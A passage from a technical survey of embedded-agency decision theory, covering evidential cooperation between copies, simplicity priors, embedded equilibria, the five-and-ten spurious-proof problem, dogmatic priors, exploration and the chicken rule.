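Each universe already fixes what the agent does. When the agent considers cooperating, it sets aside the two universes in which it defects and averages its payoff over the rest, which gives $(0.4\times 3 + 0.1\times 0)/0.5 = 2.4$. Defecting gives $(0.4\times 1 + 0.1\times 4)/0.5 = 1.6$, so the agent cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues describe such an agent as acting as if its choice decided which universe it lives in, although it lives in only one, which already includes its choice.

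### Measuring functional similarity

Agents that did not arrive at the same strategy separately may still resemble each other because they share an origin. For example, two AI systems may come from the same base model, or two animals may share genes. An agent that is unsure about such a common cause should treat facts about itself as evidence about the other agent.

To measure how strongly a prior links the two, write $\pi$ for the policy part of a universe and $\nu$ for the environment part. The *degree of functional similarity* is

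$$S(\lambda,w)=\log_2\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

where $w(\pi)$ is the total weight of all universes with that policy, and $w(\nu)$ the total weight of all universes with that environment. In the four-universe example, the agent and the other player each cooperate with probability 0.5. A universe in which they match has $S=\log_2(0.4/0.25)$, or 0.68 bits, and one in which they differ has $-1.32$ bits. The average, weighted by the prior, is 0.28 bits. This average is the *mutual information* between policy and environment, which is how much one learns about either, on average, by finding out the other.

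If the beliefs are independent, $S$ is zero everywhere and the agent behaves exactly like a decoupled one. In the example, each universe would have a weight of 0.25, so cooperating would be worth 1.5 and defecting 2.5.

Coupled beliefs can also improve predictions. The agent's total prediction loss in a universe is at most $-\log_2 w(\lambda)$. If it kept separate beliefs with the same marginal weights, the bound would be $-\log_2 w(\pi)w(\nu)$. The difference between the two bounds is $S$. In the example, coupling lowers the bound by 0.68 bits if the players match and raises it by 1.32 bits if they do not. These are only upper bounds, and Meulemans and colleagues note that a strongly coupled prior can make exactly the same predictions as its independent counterpart. However, they prove that the coupled predictor's average loss is no larger than the independent predictor's when universes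 are weighted by the coupled prior. Weighting them this way assumes that the prior is right about how common similar agents are.

The formula for "functional similarity" measures any kind of coupling, including a tendency for the players to act differently. Suppose the weights in the example were 0.1 for each universe in which the players match and 0.4 for each in which they differ. The mutual information would still be 0.28 bits, but the agent would expect the other player to do the opposite of what it does. Cooperating would be worth 0.6 and defecting 3.4. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is this broad, but keep the name because they are interested in priors where similarity causes the coupling.

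### Why a simplicity prior makes room for copies

Solomonoff induction gives more weight to universes with shorter programs, and a program that two agents share only has to be written once. Suppose an agent plays with a second player in a world whose physics takes 500 bits to describe, and the agent's program takes 1,000 bits. If the second player runs an unrelated program, also of 1,000 bits, the whole universe takes 2,500 bits. If the second player runs the same program as the agent, an instruction such as "run it again here" might take 20 bits, so the universe takes 1,520. The universe with the copy therefore has $2^{980}$ times the weight of the universe with that particular unrelated program. The degree of functional similarity is roughly the length of the agent's description plus the length of the environment's, minus the length of a description of both together.

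Meulemans and colleagues turn this into a theorem. It holds for every universal machine, every standard encoding of programs, every choice of oracle, and all finite sets of at least two actions and two percepts. It concerns universes that give every history and next action a positive probability, and whose policy and environment parts can each run on a machine with the oracle. Restrict the Solomonoff prior to these universes and rescale the weights to sum to one. Then there are no positive constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ for which

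$$C_1\,w(\pi)\,w(\nu)\;\le\; w(\lambda)\;\le\; C_2\,w(\pi)\,w(\nu)$$

in every universe. For any number of bits, however large, some policy and some environment have a greater degree of functional similarity. It follows that the prior is never independent, so the mutual information between policy and environment is always positive.

The proof builds a policy and an environment from the same complicated function, so that an observer could reconstruct the function from the behaviour of either one. If the agent's behaviour did not reflect the function, a much simpler policy would behave identically, and describing the policy and environment together would be no shorter than describing them separately. A more general version covers any pair of program templates with slots for shared subroutines, provided that behaviour reveals the subroutines and that infinitely many suitable universes share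 them.

The theorem establishes that the link exists, but not its average size or direction. To decide whether to cooperate, the agent needs to know how likely a copy is. Meulemans and colleagues argue that universes with two identical agents take about half as many bits to describe as universes with two different agents of similar complexity, and that this justifies a high prior probability for copies. Their argument compares the copy with one stranger at a time, but there are many possible strangers, and if no program is the beginning of another, their weights $2^{-\ell}$ can add up to as much as one. In the example, all the universes with a stranger could together have about $2^{20}$ times the weight of the universe with the copy, which would make the prior probability of a copy about one in a million.

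Evidence can reverse these odds. Let $m$ be the share of the strangers' weight that belongs to programs consistent with the moves seen so far. The odds in favour of a copy are then $2^{-20}$ to $m$. If the second player has matched the agent through a long, complicated series of moves, $m$ might be $2^{-30}$, which makes the odds 1,024 to 1 in favour of a copy. But if both players have always defected, and a 10-bit program can produce that behaviour, $m$ never falls below $2^{-10}$, and the odds remain at least 1,024 to 1 against a copy however long the game goes on. An agent with a simplicity prior can therefore recognise a copy from its behaviour only if that behaviour is complicated enough. Otherwise it needs other evidence, such as the other player's code.

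### How likely the twin must be

Let $s$ be the probability that the other player runs the same program as the agent. If it does not, it cooperates with probability $q$, whatever the agent does. Assume also that the agent's choice does not change $s$. With the payoffs 3, 1, 4 and 0, the conditional expectations are

$$\text{cooperate: } 3s+(1-s)\,3q \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } s+(1-s)(3q+1)$$

and cooperating is better by

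$$2s-(1-s)=3s-1$$

The agent should therefore cooperate, by the evidential rule, exactly when $s$ is above one third:

| $s$ | $q$ | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.08 | 1.48 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.76 | 3.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.80 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.85 | 2.35 |

The probability $q$ affects both values but not the difference between them. Defecting against a stranger gains one point whether or not the stranger cooperates, while cooperating with a copy gains two points.

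The threshold depends on the payoffs. Meulemans and colleagues use 2, 1, 3 and 0, which puts it at one half. If the reward for defecting against a cooperator rises from 4 to 5, $q$ no longer cancels out, and $s$ must exceed $(1+q)/(3+q)$. The threshold is then one third if strangers always defect and one half if they always cooperate.

The rate at which two players make the same choice differs from $s$ because strangers also agree by chance. If strangers cooperate half the time, an $s$ of one third corresponds to a match rate of two thirds. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), an experiment on language models, random answers to a set of decision-theory questions agree about 34.1 percent of the time.

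An agent with independent beliefs cannot use $s$ in this way. Suppose its self-model gives cooperation a probability of 0.5, and it believes that $s$ is 0.5 and $q$ is 0.2. It can calculate that the other player will cooperate with probability $0.5\times 0.5+0.5\times 0.2=0.35$. But it uses this probability for both of its actions, so cooperating is worth $3\times 0.35=1.05$ and defecting is worth $3\times 0.35+1=2.05$. Defecting is worth one point more whatever the values of $s$ and $q$, even when $s$ is 1.

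### Discovering a copy through play

Meulemans and colleagues also show how two identical agents could discover that they are identical by playing against each other. The agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, see each other's moves, and care only about the current round. Each initially assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other running the same policy, and probability $1-\alpha$ to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same prior over deterministic policies. The agents have the same beliefs and break ties in the same way, so they always make the same move, but neither knows this at the start.

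Let $m$ now be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have made the moves seen so far. An independent opponent would have matched the agent only by luck, so after any run of identical moves

$$s=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1. At first $m$ is 1 and $s$ is 0.1, so both agents defect. If $m$ then falls to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 over three rounds of mutual defection, $s$ rises to 0.18, 0.27 and 0.36. The last value is above one third, so both agents cooperate in the fourth round. They keep cooperating, because further matching moves can only lower $m$.

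A different prior leads to the opposite outcome. If policies that defect forever against a defector have a prior probability of 0.3, $m$ can't fall below 0.3 while both agents defect. Then $s$ never rises above 0.27, and neither agent ever cooperates. The agents are exact copies in both cases, and only their prior determines whether they learn this in time to benefit.

A decoupled agent can reach the same cooperation through a false belief. The calculation for independent beliefs assumed that the agent knows the moves are simultaneous. An agent that has to learn how its environment works may also consider the hypothesis that the environment copies its current move. Meulemans and colleagues show that if this hypothesis has prior probability $\alpha$, the agent starts cooperating under the same condition as before. It falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other player to cooperate,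 but nothing it observes contradicts this. AIXI could therefore also end up cooperating with a copy, if it gave enough weight to a program that copies its move. Meulemans and colleagues think that a high weight is harder to justify for a copying environment than for a universe with two identical agents.

### Embedded equilibria

Nash equilibrium assumes that if one player changed policy, the others would keep theirs. Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium that drop this assumption.

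Policies and beliefs form a *subjective embedded equilibrium* if each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own belief $\rho$, and $\rho$ gives every history its true probability. In the approximate version, the believed and true probabilities of any event may differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Mutual cooperation between twins is an example. Each agent believes that the other cooperates if and only if it does so itself. Cooperating is then the best response, and since both cooperate, no observation conflicts with the belief.

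An agent that is certain to cooperate gives defection a probability of zero, so probabilities conditional on its defecting are undefined. The definition uses a limit to supply them. Suppose the agent's beliefs give probability $1-\varepsilon$ to mutual cooperation and $\varepsilon$ to mutual defection. For every positive $\varepsilon$, the probability that the other player defects if the agent does is 1, so it is also 1 in the limit as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

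In an *embedded equilibrium*, the agents must also respond to the actual universe, and for moves that no one makes, they must all use the same *dependency distribution*, which specifies how their policies are related. This distribution might come from kinship, or from a designer who makes a program play against itself. If it specifies that the players are twins, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium of the one-round prisoner's dilemma, though not a Nash equilibrium. If it specifies that they are independent, the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium. Under this definition, whether cooperation is rational therefore depends on the dependency distribution, which the players cannot learn from their moves alone because it concerns moves they do not make.

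Embedded equilibria also differ from the correlated equilibria of ordinary game theory, in which players follow signals from a shared device such as a traffic light. Players in a correlated equilibrium do not treat their own deviations as evidence that others are deviating, so a driver who runs a red light does not infer that other drivers are running theirs.

The main convergence theorem covers infinitely repeated games in which players know their own payoffs and see every move. Suppose each player follows an embedded best response, and its beliefs have a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty. Then for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a time after which, with probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the players' policies and beliefs form an $\varepsilon$-subjective embedded equilibrium of the rest of the game. If the players also have the same mixture $\rho$, their play comes close to an approximate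 embedded equilibrium. When the players see different things or must learn their rewards, they still approach a version of subjective equilibrium that allows for private but correlated histories.

### The reflective universal inductor

These theorems assume a grain of truth, so one of the agent's universes must contain the agent and any copies of it. Reflective oracles can provide such a universe, but ordinary programs cannot, for the same reason they cannot compute AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues extend the earlier results to agents with coupled beliefs and propose an alternative to reflective oracles, the *reflective universal inductor*.

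The inductor is a universal mixture $\rho$ over machines that can query an oracle about $\rho$ itself. Each query specifies a string of bits, a possible next bit and a threshold $p$. The oracle answers 1 if $\rho$ gives that next bit a probability above $p$ and 0 if below. If the probability equals $p$, the oracle may give either answer, as a reflective oracle may. A machine can find the probability to within a thousandth in about ten queries by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. An agent can use these answers to plan, and a universe can contain several agents that consult the same predictor. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an inductor exists for every universal prior that a program can approximate from below, but they do not know whether it is unique.

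The two devices compare as follows:

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What a query concerns | The output of any one machine | The forecast of the mixture $\rho$ |
| Machines that never answer | The oracle reassigns their missing probability to 0 or 1 | The missing probability stays out of the mixture |
| Agents' priors | May differ | Must be the same |
| Queries per output bit | No limit | A limit that the machine computes in advance |
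| Planning | Exact, with an infinite horizon | Approximate, over finitely many steps |

The difference in the second row appears in the earlier example of a machine that outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. A reflective oracle might treat this machine as outputting 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. The inductor uses 0.3 and 0.5 and leaves out the remaining 0.2, as ordinary Solomonoff induction does.

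The limit on queries rules out exact planning, so an agent that uses the inductor plans a finite number of steps ahead and accepts a small error. Such agents still approach a subjective equilibrium if the number of steps grows without bound and the error shrinks to zero. But Meulemans and colleagues construct a computable environment and a universal machine for which an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead never approaches its best response, even though its beliefs contain a grain of truth. The result also applies to Self-AIXI and refutes the conjecture of Catt and colleagues that their "sensible off-policy" condition holds for all reasonable hypothesis classes.

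Both devices also make mutual prediction easier than it would be for real agents. All agents consult the same oracle, whose answers are already consistent with one another. Meulemans and colleagues describe this as a kind of precomputed consistency. A practical agent would have to approximate the predictor, and would probably lose the grain of truth as a result. Meulemans and colleagues leave open how much of the theory would still hold in that case.

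### Equilibria with false beliefs

A subjective equilibrium requires agents to be right only about what actually happens. Suppose two strangers run unrelated programs, but each is convinced that the other is a copy. Both cooperate in every round and get 3, as they expected. Either would get 4 by defecting alone, but each believes it would get 1, so neither tries. Even in games with known payoffs, such untested false beliefs are enough to make subjective equilibria differ from embedded ones. Meulemans and colleagues prove that some subjective equilibria produce a pattern of play that no embedded equilibrium produces.

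If the agents must also learn their rewards, then for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, some beliefs make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. The same is true of subjective Nash equilibria, so the problem is not specific to agents that reason about copies. Convergence to a subjective embedded equilibrium is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned which other agents resemble it.

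A mistake about $s$ can lower the agent's score. Suppose only one opponent in ten is a copy, but the agent believes half are. It cooperates, and by the formula $3s-1$ it earns an average of 0.7 points less per game than a group of identical agents who all defected.

### Whether the correlation is a reason to act

Causal decision theorists can accept everything said so far about prediction and still object to cooperating, because defecting scores one point more when the other player's move is held fixed.

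*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) defends the causal side. Neal thinks the debate over Newcomb's problem has gone wrong because philosophers discuss it in the abstract, with a predictor of mysterious powers. The paper describes predictors that could exist today, which use ordinary statistical patterns and are just accurate enough for the evidential rule to recommend taking one box. The participant has plenty of time to think after the boxes are filled, but no thought can change what is in them. Neal finds it clear that the participant should take both boxes, and similarly concludes that a player in the prisoner's dilemma should not cooperate merely because others who reason similarly tend to cooperate.

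Neal makes an exception for a nearly perfect predictor, which would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. If an accurate simulation of a mind is itself conscious, participants could not tell whether they were the real person or the simulation. Suppose a participant gives each possibility a probability of one half and wants the real person to have the money. Taking one box then has a 50 percent chance of causing a gain of a million dollars, while taking both has a 50 percent chance of gaining an extra thousand, so the causal rule now recommends taking one box. This exception does not apply to the twins, because neither player is a simulation whose choice determines the other's.

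Meulemans and colleagues answer that the causal rule suits an agent that stands outside the system it models, because its actions really are interventions from outside. An embedded agent's deliberation is a process inside the universe, and nothing from outside sets its action. Imagining such an intervention on one twin means imagining that the two programs give different outputs, which cannot happen if they are exact copies in the same situation. They conclude that an agent using the causal rule ignores evidence, predicts less accurately and therefore does worse.

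A causal agent could also predict its copy accurately. With the same universes and weights as an evidential agent, it could learn that the other player is a copy, defect, and then correctly predict that the copy has defected too. The two agents differ only in their forecasts for actions they are still considering, and the dispute is over whether those forecasts should treat the action as evidence. The theorems about convergence and simplicity priors support the belief that other minds choose as one does, but they do not show that one should act on it. Meulemans and colleagues build their agents on the evidential rule because it makes new forms of cooperation possible and because it fits current predictive models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow interventions. A causal decision theorist would regard the cooperation as a benefit of the rule, not as proof that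 the rule is rational.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) proposes comparing decision theories by imposing each one on a whole population and measuring the outcomes, because claims that one theory outperforms another often leave performance undefined. For pairs of twins, everyone would get 3 under the evidential rule and 1 under the causal rule. A defender of the causal rule can reply that this test changes both players' choices at once, while each player controls only one. Defenders of functional decision theory, which evaluates the outputs of the shared program, accept the comparison but have to explain what it means for a fixed program to have given a different output. Meulemans and colleagues think they can avoid that question because their agent is unsure which program it is running.

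Evidentialists also have to check that the correlation still holds given what the agent knows about its own reasoning. As part of the definition of Newcomb's problem, Neal requires that nothing the participant knows change the probability that the prediction is correct, given the choice. An exact copy in the same situation meets this condition because it goes through the same reasoning, but an opponent who only tends to choose as the agent does may not. If an agent starts with $s$ at 0.5 and then notices that its decision depends on an argument few others would think of, it might lower $s$ to 0.2, where the evidential rule also recommends defecting.

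## Beliefs about the choices one will not make

To decide whether to cooperate with its copy, an agent has to compare the consequences of cooperating and defecting. The better it predicts itself, the harder this becomes. Once it is certain that it will cooperate, probabilities conditional on its defecting are undefined, because calculating them means dividing zero by zero. If it is only almost certain, they are defined, but they depend on tiny probabilities for which the agent may have no evidence.

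### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that wants as much money as possible can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. If it reasons about itself by formal proof, it can make the wrong choice. The post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing this problem. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent follows the policy that would have seemed best before it observed anything.

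In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe a simple agent of this kind. The agent is a program $A$, and the world is a program $U$ that returns 5 if the agent takes the five and 10 if it takes the ten. The agent has the source code of both. It spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form

$$(A=5 \rightarrow U=x)\ \text{ and }\ (A=10 \rightarrow U=y)$$

where $x$ and $y$ can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with $x$ greater than $y$, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

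In formal logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. So if the agent takes the five, every sentence that begins "if the agent takes the ten" is true, including "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing".

The argument also uses Löb's theorem. Let $\Box P$ mean that a formal system can prove $P$. The theorem states that if the system can prove $\Box P \rightarrow P$, then it can prove $P$. In the argument, $P$ is the sentence "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0".

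1. Suppose that $P$ is provable.
2. Then the agent finds a proof of a sentence of the right form if it searches for long enough. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the five.
3. The world returns 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
4. The agent does not take the ten, so the second half of $P$ is true because its condition is false.
5. Steps 1 to 4 use only the source code, so the system can carry them out. It has now proved $\Box P \rightarrow P$.
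6. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove $P$ without the supposition in step 1.
7. The agent finds a proof and takes the five.

Nothing in this proof is false, but Demski and Garrabrant call it *spurious* because the agent rejects the ten based on a conditional that is true only because the agent rejects the ten. Searching longer only makes the agent more certain to find the proof. Löb's original theorem allows proofs of any length, while a real search has to end, but Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version for reasoners with limited resources.

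### The order of the search

The post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the agent may not act on a proof just because it exists, since it might first find a proof that favours the ten. The objection does not apply to the program above, which takes the five after any proof that ranks it higher and never stops for a proof that ranks the ten higher. But Demski and Garrabrant admit that this program is lopsided. A more even-handed agent would act on whichever ranking it proved first. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the ten, because the correct ranking follows easily from the world's code. It could still fail in a world whose code is harder to analyse, because the correct proof would be longer, while a spurious one could bypass the complicated part.

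*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) works out exactly how the search order matters for one class of agents. These agents use a halting oracle to check whether a sentence is provable. For each action, the agent goes down a list of possible payoffs and records the first one for which it can prove "if I take this action, I get this payoff". It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

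Suppose the list for the five starts with 5 and the list for the ten starts with 0. If the agent could prove that it does not take the ten, it could also prove that the ten yields 0. It would then record 5 and 0, and take the five. So if "the agent does not take the ten" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, and the agent takes the five. If the list for the ten starts with 10 instead, the agent records 10 at once and takes the ten. Benson-Tilsen proves that the choice depends only on the true payoffs, the first entry on each list and the rule for breaking ties. The harmful self-knowledge in this model is therefore the agent's knowledge of the order in which it will look for proofs.

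### Beliefs that experience never corrects

Agents that learn from experience have a similar problem. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives an example with a logical inductor, a predictor whose probabilities are the prices in a market of trading programs. One rich trader bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the ten, and 5 if it takes the five. The agent uses the market's prices to choose, so it takes the five. The market cancels the bet on the ten because the agent didn't take it, and the bet on the five was accurate, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bets in the next round.

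Bayesian learners can keep false beliefs in the same way. The convergence theorems guarantee accurate forecasts only *on-policy*, that is, for the histories that the agent's own behaviour produces. AIXI, for example, learns the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it does not take.

Suppose an agent faces the two bills every day and cares only about that day's payoff. It has a joint model with three hypotheses, all of which agree that taking the five yields \$5:

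| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Daily chance that the agent takes the ten | Payoff from the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always five | 0.6 | 0 | Never arises |
| Worthless ten | 0.3 | 0.02 | \$0 |
| Genuine ten | 0.1 | 0.02 | \$10 |

If the agent takes the ten, "always five" is false, and the odds are 3 to 1 in favor of "worthless ten" over "genuine ten". The agent therefore values the ten at \$2.50 and takes the five. Each time it does so, "worthless ten" and "genuine ten" both lose 2 percent of their weight relative to "always five", so the odds between them stay at 3 to 1. After 500 days, the probability the agent assigns to taking the ten the next day has fallen from 0.008 to less than one in a million, but it still values the ten at \$2.50. If the bill is genuine, the agent loses \$5 a day while predicting its own actions and payoffs almost perfectly. Its prior contains a grain of truth,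 since "always five" describes everything that happens.

An agent that cared about later days would probably try the ten, because it would expect to lose \$2.50 once and have one chance in four of gaining \$5 on every day after that. But Leike and Hutter prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that planning ahead does not always help. For any computable policy, they construct a *dogmatic prior* that gives a large weight to a "hell" environment. Hell behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture of environments as long as the agent follows the policy, and gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it.

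For a chosen threshold $\varepsilon$, their prior gives hell a weight of $1/2$ and the ordinary mixture a weight of $\varepsilon/2$. Both predict the same percepts while the agent keeps to the policy, so after any such history the weights, scaled to sum to one, are

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, hell has a weight of about 0.91. Suppose a robot's policy is to use the left-hand door, which gives a reward of 0.2 per step. The right-hand door would give 1 per step. On a scale where a reward of 1 forever is worth 1, the robot values the right-hand door at no more than about 0.09, even if the ordinary mixture predicts the highest possible reward there. It therefore uses the left-hand door forever. It would switch only if it came to expect less than about 0.09 from the left-hand door.

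This prior is contrived, but it is a legitimate universal prior because it gives every computable environment some weight. With a prior based on program length, hell would have a small weight if the policy took many bits to describe. But program length depends on the choice of universal machine, and Leike and Hutter see no accepted way to choose a natural one. They also prove that for an agent with a finite lifetime, every policy is uniquely optimal under some universal prior.

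In repeated games with known payoffs, false beliefs about actions not taken do less harm to decoupled players. Meulemans and colleagues cite Kalai and Lehrer's theorem that any play such beliefs sustain also occurs in some Nash equilibrium.

### Keeping every action possible

The simplest fix is to forbid certainty. Meulemans and colleagues do this by requiring a grain of uncertainty for their embedded best response. The agent can still be 99.9999 percent sure of its next action, so it keeps almost all of its self-knowledge and never has to divide by zero.

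The condition ensures that the agent's expectations are defined, but not that they are accurate. In the example with the two bills, taking the ten always had a positive probability, but the agent's estimate of its value was still wrong. A commenter on *Two Major Obstacles* suggested forcing the market to give each action a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, so that the misleading trader would lose money. Another commenter replied that a conditional bet loses money only if its condition comes true, so the agent would actually have to take the ten sometimes.

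The small probability may also come from the wrong source. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that will take its best action only if cosmic rays hit it. If it takes this action, it must be damaged, and it would pay a large sum to be reset. Suppose that a reset costs \$20 and that only a damaged agent would take the ten. Taking the ten then seems to be worth −\$10, so the agent takes the five. Damage is correlated with taking the ten, but deliberately choosing the ten would not cause any damage.

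The same reasoning can also preserve a good habit. An agent that always takes the ten would conclude that if it took the five, it must be damaged, and so value the five at −\$15. People may think this way too. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, someone who knows they will take the ten imagines taking the five and thinks, "I'd have to be blind!" The thought is absurd but harmless, because they still take the ten.

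Uncertainty does not rule out spurious proofs either. An agent that is 95 percent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still assume that it does and go through the whole argument.

### Random exploration

*Epsilon-exploration* instead makes the agent try every action occasionally, by having it take a random action with some small probability $\varepsilon$. If the agent with the two bills takes the ten at random on one day in a hundred, it will wait 100 days on average for its first ten. That observation rules out "worthless ten", and from then on the agent chooses the ten except when it explores. Likewise, any reward after a departure from the dogmatic policy would prove that the robot is not in hell.

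The obvious drawback of random actions is that some are disastrous. If each of 1,000 decisions carries a 1 percent chance of a fatal random action, the agent has about one chance in 23,000 of surviving them all.

Exploration also limits the agent's self-knowledge, because it works only if the agent cannot tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise the agent could learn that the ten is genuine when it explores and go on believing that it is worthless when it does not. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule under which the agent takes a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do. The agent can still know its habits but can never be certain of its next action.

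Even then, a random action may be poor evidence about a deliberate one. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read the agent's source code and wants a guard who would not steal even with no risk of getting caught. A random theft might benefit the agent, because the interviewer could not have predicted it or might excuse it as a single lapse. If the agent concluded that theft is profitable and began to steal on purpose, the interviewer would see this in its code and not hire it.

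*Two Major Obstacles* describes a similar problem in which the agent receives the bill it takes, plus a much larger reward if a predictor expected it to take the five. The predictor knows exactly as much as the agent does, so it cannot foresee when the agent will explore. Suppose the extra reward is \$100 times the predictor's probability for the five, and the agent explores by switching to the other bill on 1 percent of days:

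| The agent's habit | Payoff on a normal day | Payoff on an exploration day |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the five | \$104 | \$109 |
| Takes the ten | \$11 | \$6 |

With either habit, the agent observes that the ten pays \$5 more than the five, so it settles on the ten. It then earns \$11 on most days, although the opposite habit would earn it \$104. The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar ability that tries to imitate the agent. The agent's random defections are unrelated to the opponent's prediction, so they earn more than cooperating would. The agent therefore learns to defect, and the opponent learns to expect defection.

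In each case, the random choice separates the action from the reasoning that normally produces it. Scientists likewise randomise experiments to separate a treatment's effect from the reasons people received it. Exploration therefore measures the effect of an action, which is the quantity used in causal decision theory, but it removes the correlation between the agent's reasoning and other agents' predictions from the data. A causal decision theorist can accept this in the prisoner's dilemma and defend defecting. But even a causal agent would want to become honest if it could choose its habits before the interviewer read its code, and it would not learn the benefit of becoming honest from random thefts.

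### Refusing to know one's own action

Another repair prevents the agent from proving what it will do. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) describes Vladimir Nesov's proposed rule, called "playing chicken with the universe". The agent first checks whether its formal system proves that it will not take some action. If so, it takes that action immediately. Otherwise it looks for a provable payoff for each action and takes the action with the highest one.

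Suppose the system proved that the agent gets nothing if it takes the ten. The world's code also lets the system prove that the agent gets 10 if it takes the ten. Together these imply that the agent does not take the ten, so the system would prove that too. But the chicken rule would then make the agent take the ten, and the system would have proved something false. A sound system, one that proves only truths, therefore cannot prove the spurious conditional. The agent finds the correct payoffs and takes the ten. Slepnev shows that the same rule makes the agent take one box in Newcomb's problem, and notes that the proof also works for a prisoner's dilemma between identical programs.

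Someone outside the agent can predict that it will take the ten by assuming that the agent's proof system is sound. The system cannot prove that the agent will take the ten, because such a proof would also show that it does not take the five, and the agent would then take the five. The agent knows what each action would bring, but not which action it will choose.

Benson-Tilsen proves that, for agents that know their search order, a strategy like this is the only one that guarantees the best available action. The agent must first check, for each action, whether it can prove that the action yields the best possible payoff, or an imaginary payoff better than any real one. In the imaginary case, if the agent could prove that it will not take an action, it could also prove that the action yields the imaginary payoff, and so would take it. A sound system can therefore never contain such a proof.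 Benson-Tilsen still finds it unsatisfactory that the agent deliberately limits its self-knowledge, and does not know whether an agent able to edit its code would keep the rule. If the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs, the closest equivalent is to take any action that has probability zero, but this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitely small value.

The post *two issues with playing chicken with the universe* suggests that the agent could instead prove something closely linked to its action. Brain scans might show that it will imagine only the number 5, and that it would have to imagine 10 before choosing the ten. Together, these imply that it will not choose the ten. An agent with a halting oracle would notice this, and the chicken rule would apply. An agent with a limited search might derive a spurious conditional from the scans without ever proving that it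 will not choose the ten, so the objection is more serious for real machines.

A more drastic approach is to hide the agent's source code from the part that searches for proofs. The spurious argument then fails at its second step, because the prover cannot deduce what the agent would do with a proof. In a discussion under *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, one commenter observed that this brings back the Cartesian barrier between the decision process and the rest of the world. AIXI has such a barrier and avoids spurious proofs in the same way. Hiding the code also prevents the agent from searching the world for copies of it, and recognising copies by deduction was one of Benson-Tilsen's reasons for studying agents that reason about themselves. The barrier does not solve the problem of a dogmatic prior, which can trap even an agent with no self-model.

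## Agents modelled as part of the physical world

Hiding an agent's code from its own reasoning prevents spurious proofs, but it also rules out much of what the agent could learn about itself. Several research groups have instead made the agent an ordinary part of the world it models and acts in. They usually call this an *embedded agent*.

### Four complications

*Embedded Agency* lists four ways in which an embedded agent differs from AIXI. The embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and it is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. These complications overlap. For example, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, in which case its output occurs in more than one place.

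AIXI's definition specifies where its actions enter the world. An embedded agent has no fixed channels, so it would have to learn from evidence where its actions enter the world (embodiment) and where else the same decision occurs (correlation). It is also vulnerable, because it is made of ordinary parts that heat or radiation can change. Self-reference makes self-prediction harder, because a prediction about the agent can alter what the agent does. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road still under construction, when the builders can see the map and are determined to prove it wrong.

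Everything is harder to learn when the world is too large for the agent to model exactly. An exact model of a world that contains the agent would include an exact model of the agent, so it could not fit inside the agent. The agent's prior then has no grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true world zero probability. A Bayesian predictor is still guaranteed a total log loss that exceeds that of any hypothesis in its class by at most a fixed amount, but its beliefs may never settle. Suppose a predictor watches a fair coin and considers only the hypotheses that heads has probability 0.6 and that it has probability 0.4. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, heads or tails typically leads by about 100, which gives odds of more than $10^{17}$ to 1 in favour of a false hypothesis. The lead changes sides infinitely often,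 so the predictor keeps switching between near-certainty in 0.6 and near-certainty in 0.4. An agent's beliefs about itself could keep switching in the same way if all its hypotheses about itself are wrong.

### An agent made of bits on the world's tape

Orseau and Ring remove the boundary between agent and world in two stages. First, they let the environment rewrite the agent's memory and code. At each time step, the agent proposes its next program, and the environment returns the program the agent will actually have, which may be different. A separate machine with unlimited computing power still does the agent's computing. In the second stage, the environment does that computing too. The world is then a Turing machine with several tapes, and the agent is the contents of one tape.

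Let $\pi_t$ be the contents of the agent's tape at step $t$. The value of a history of such contents is

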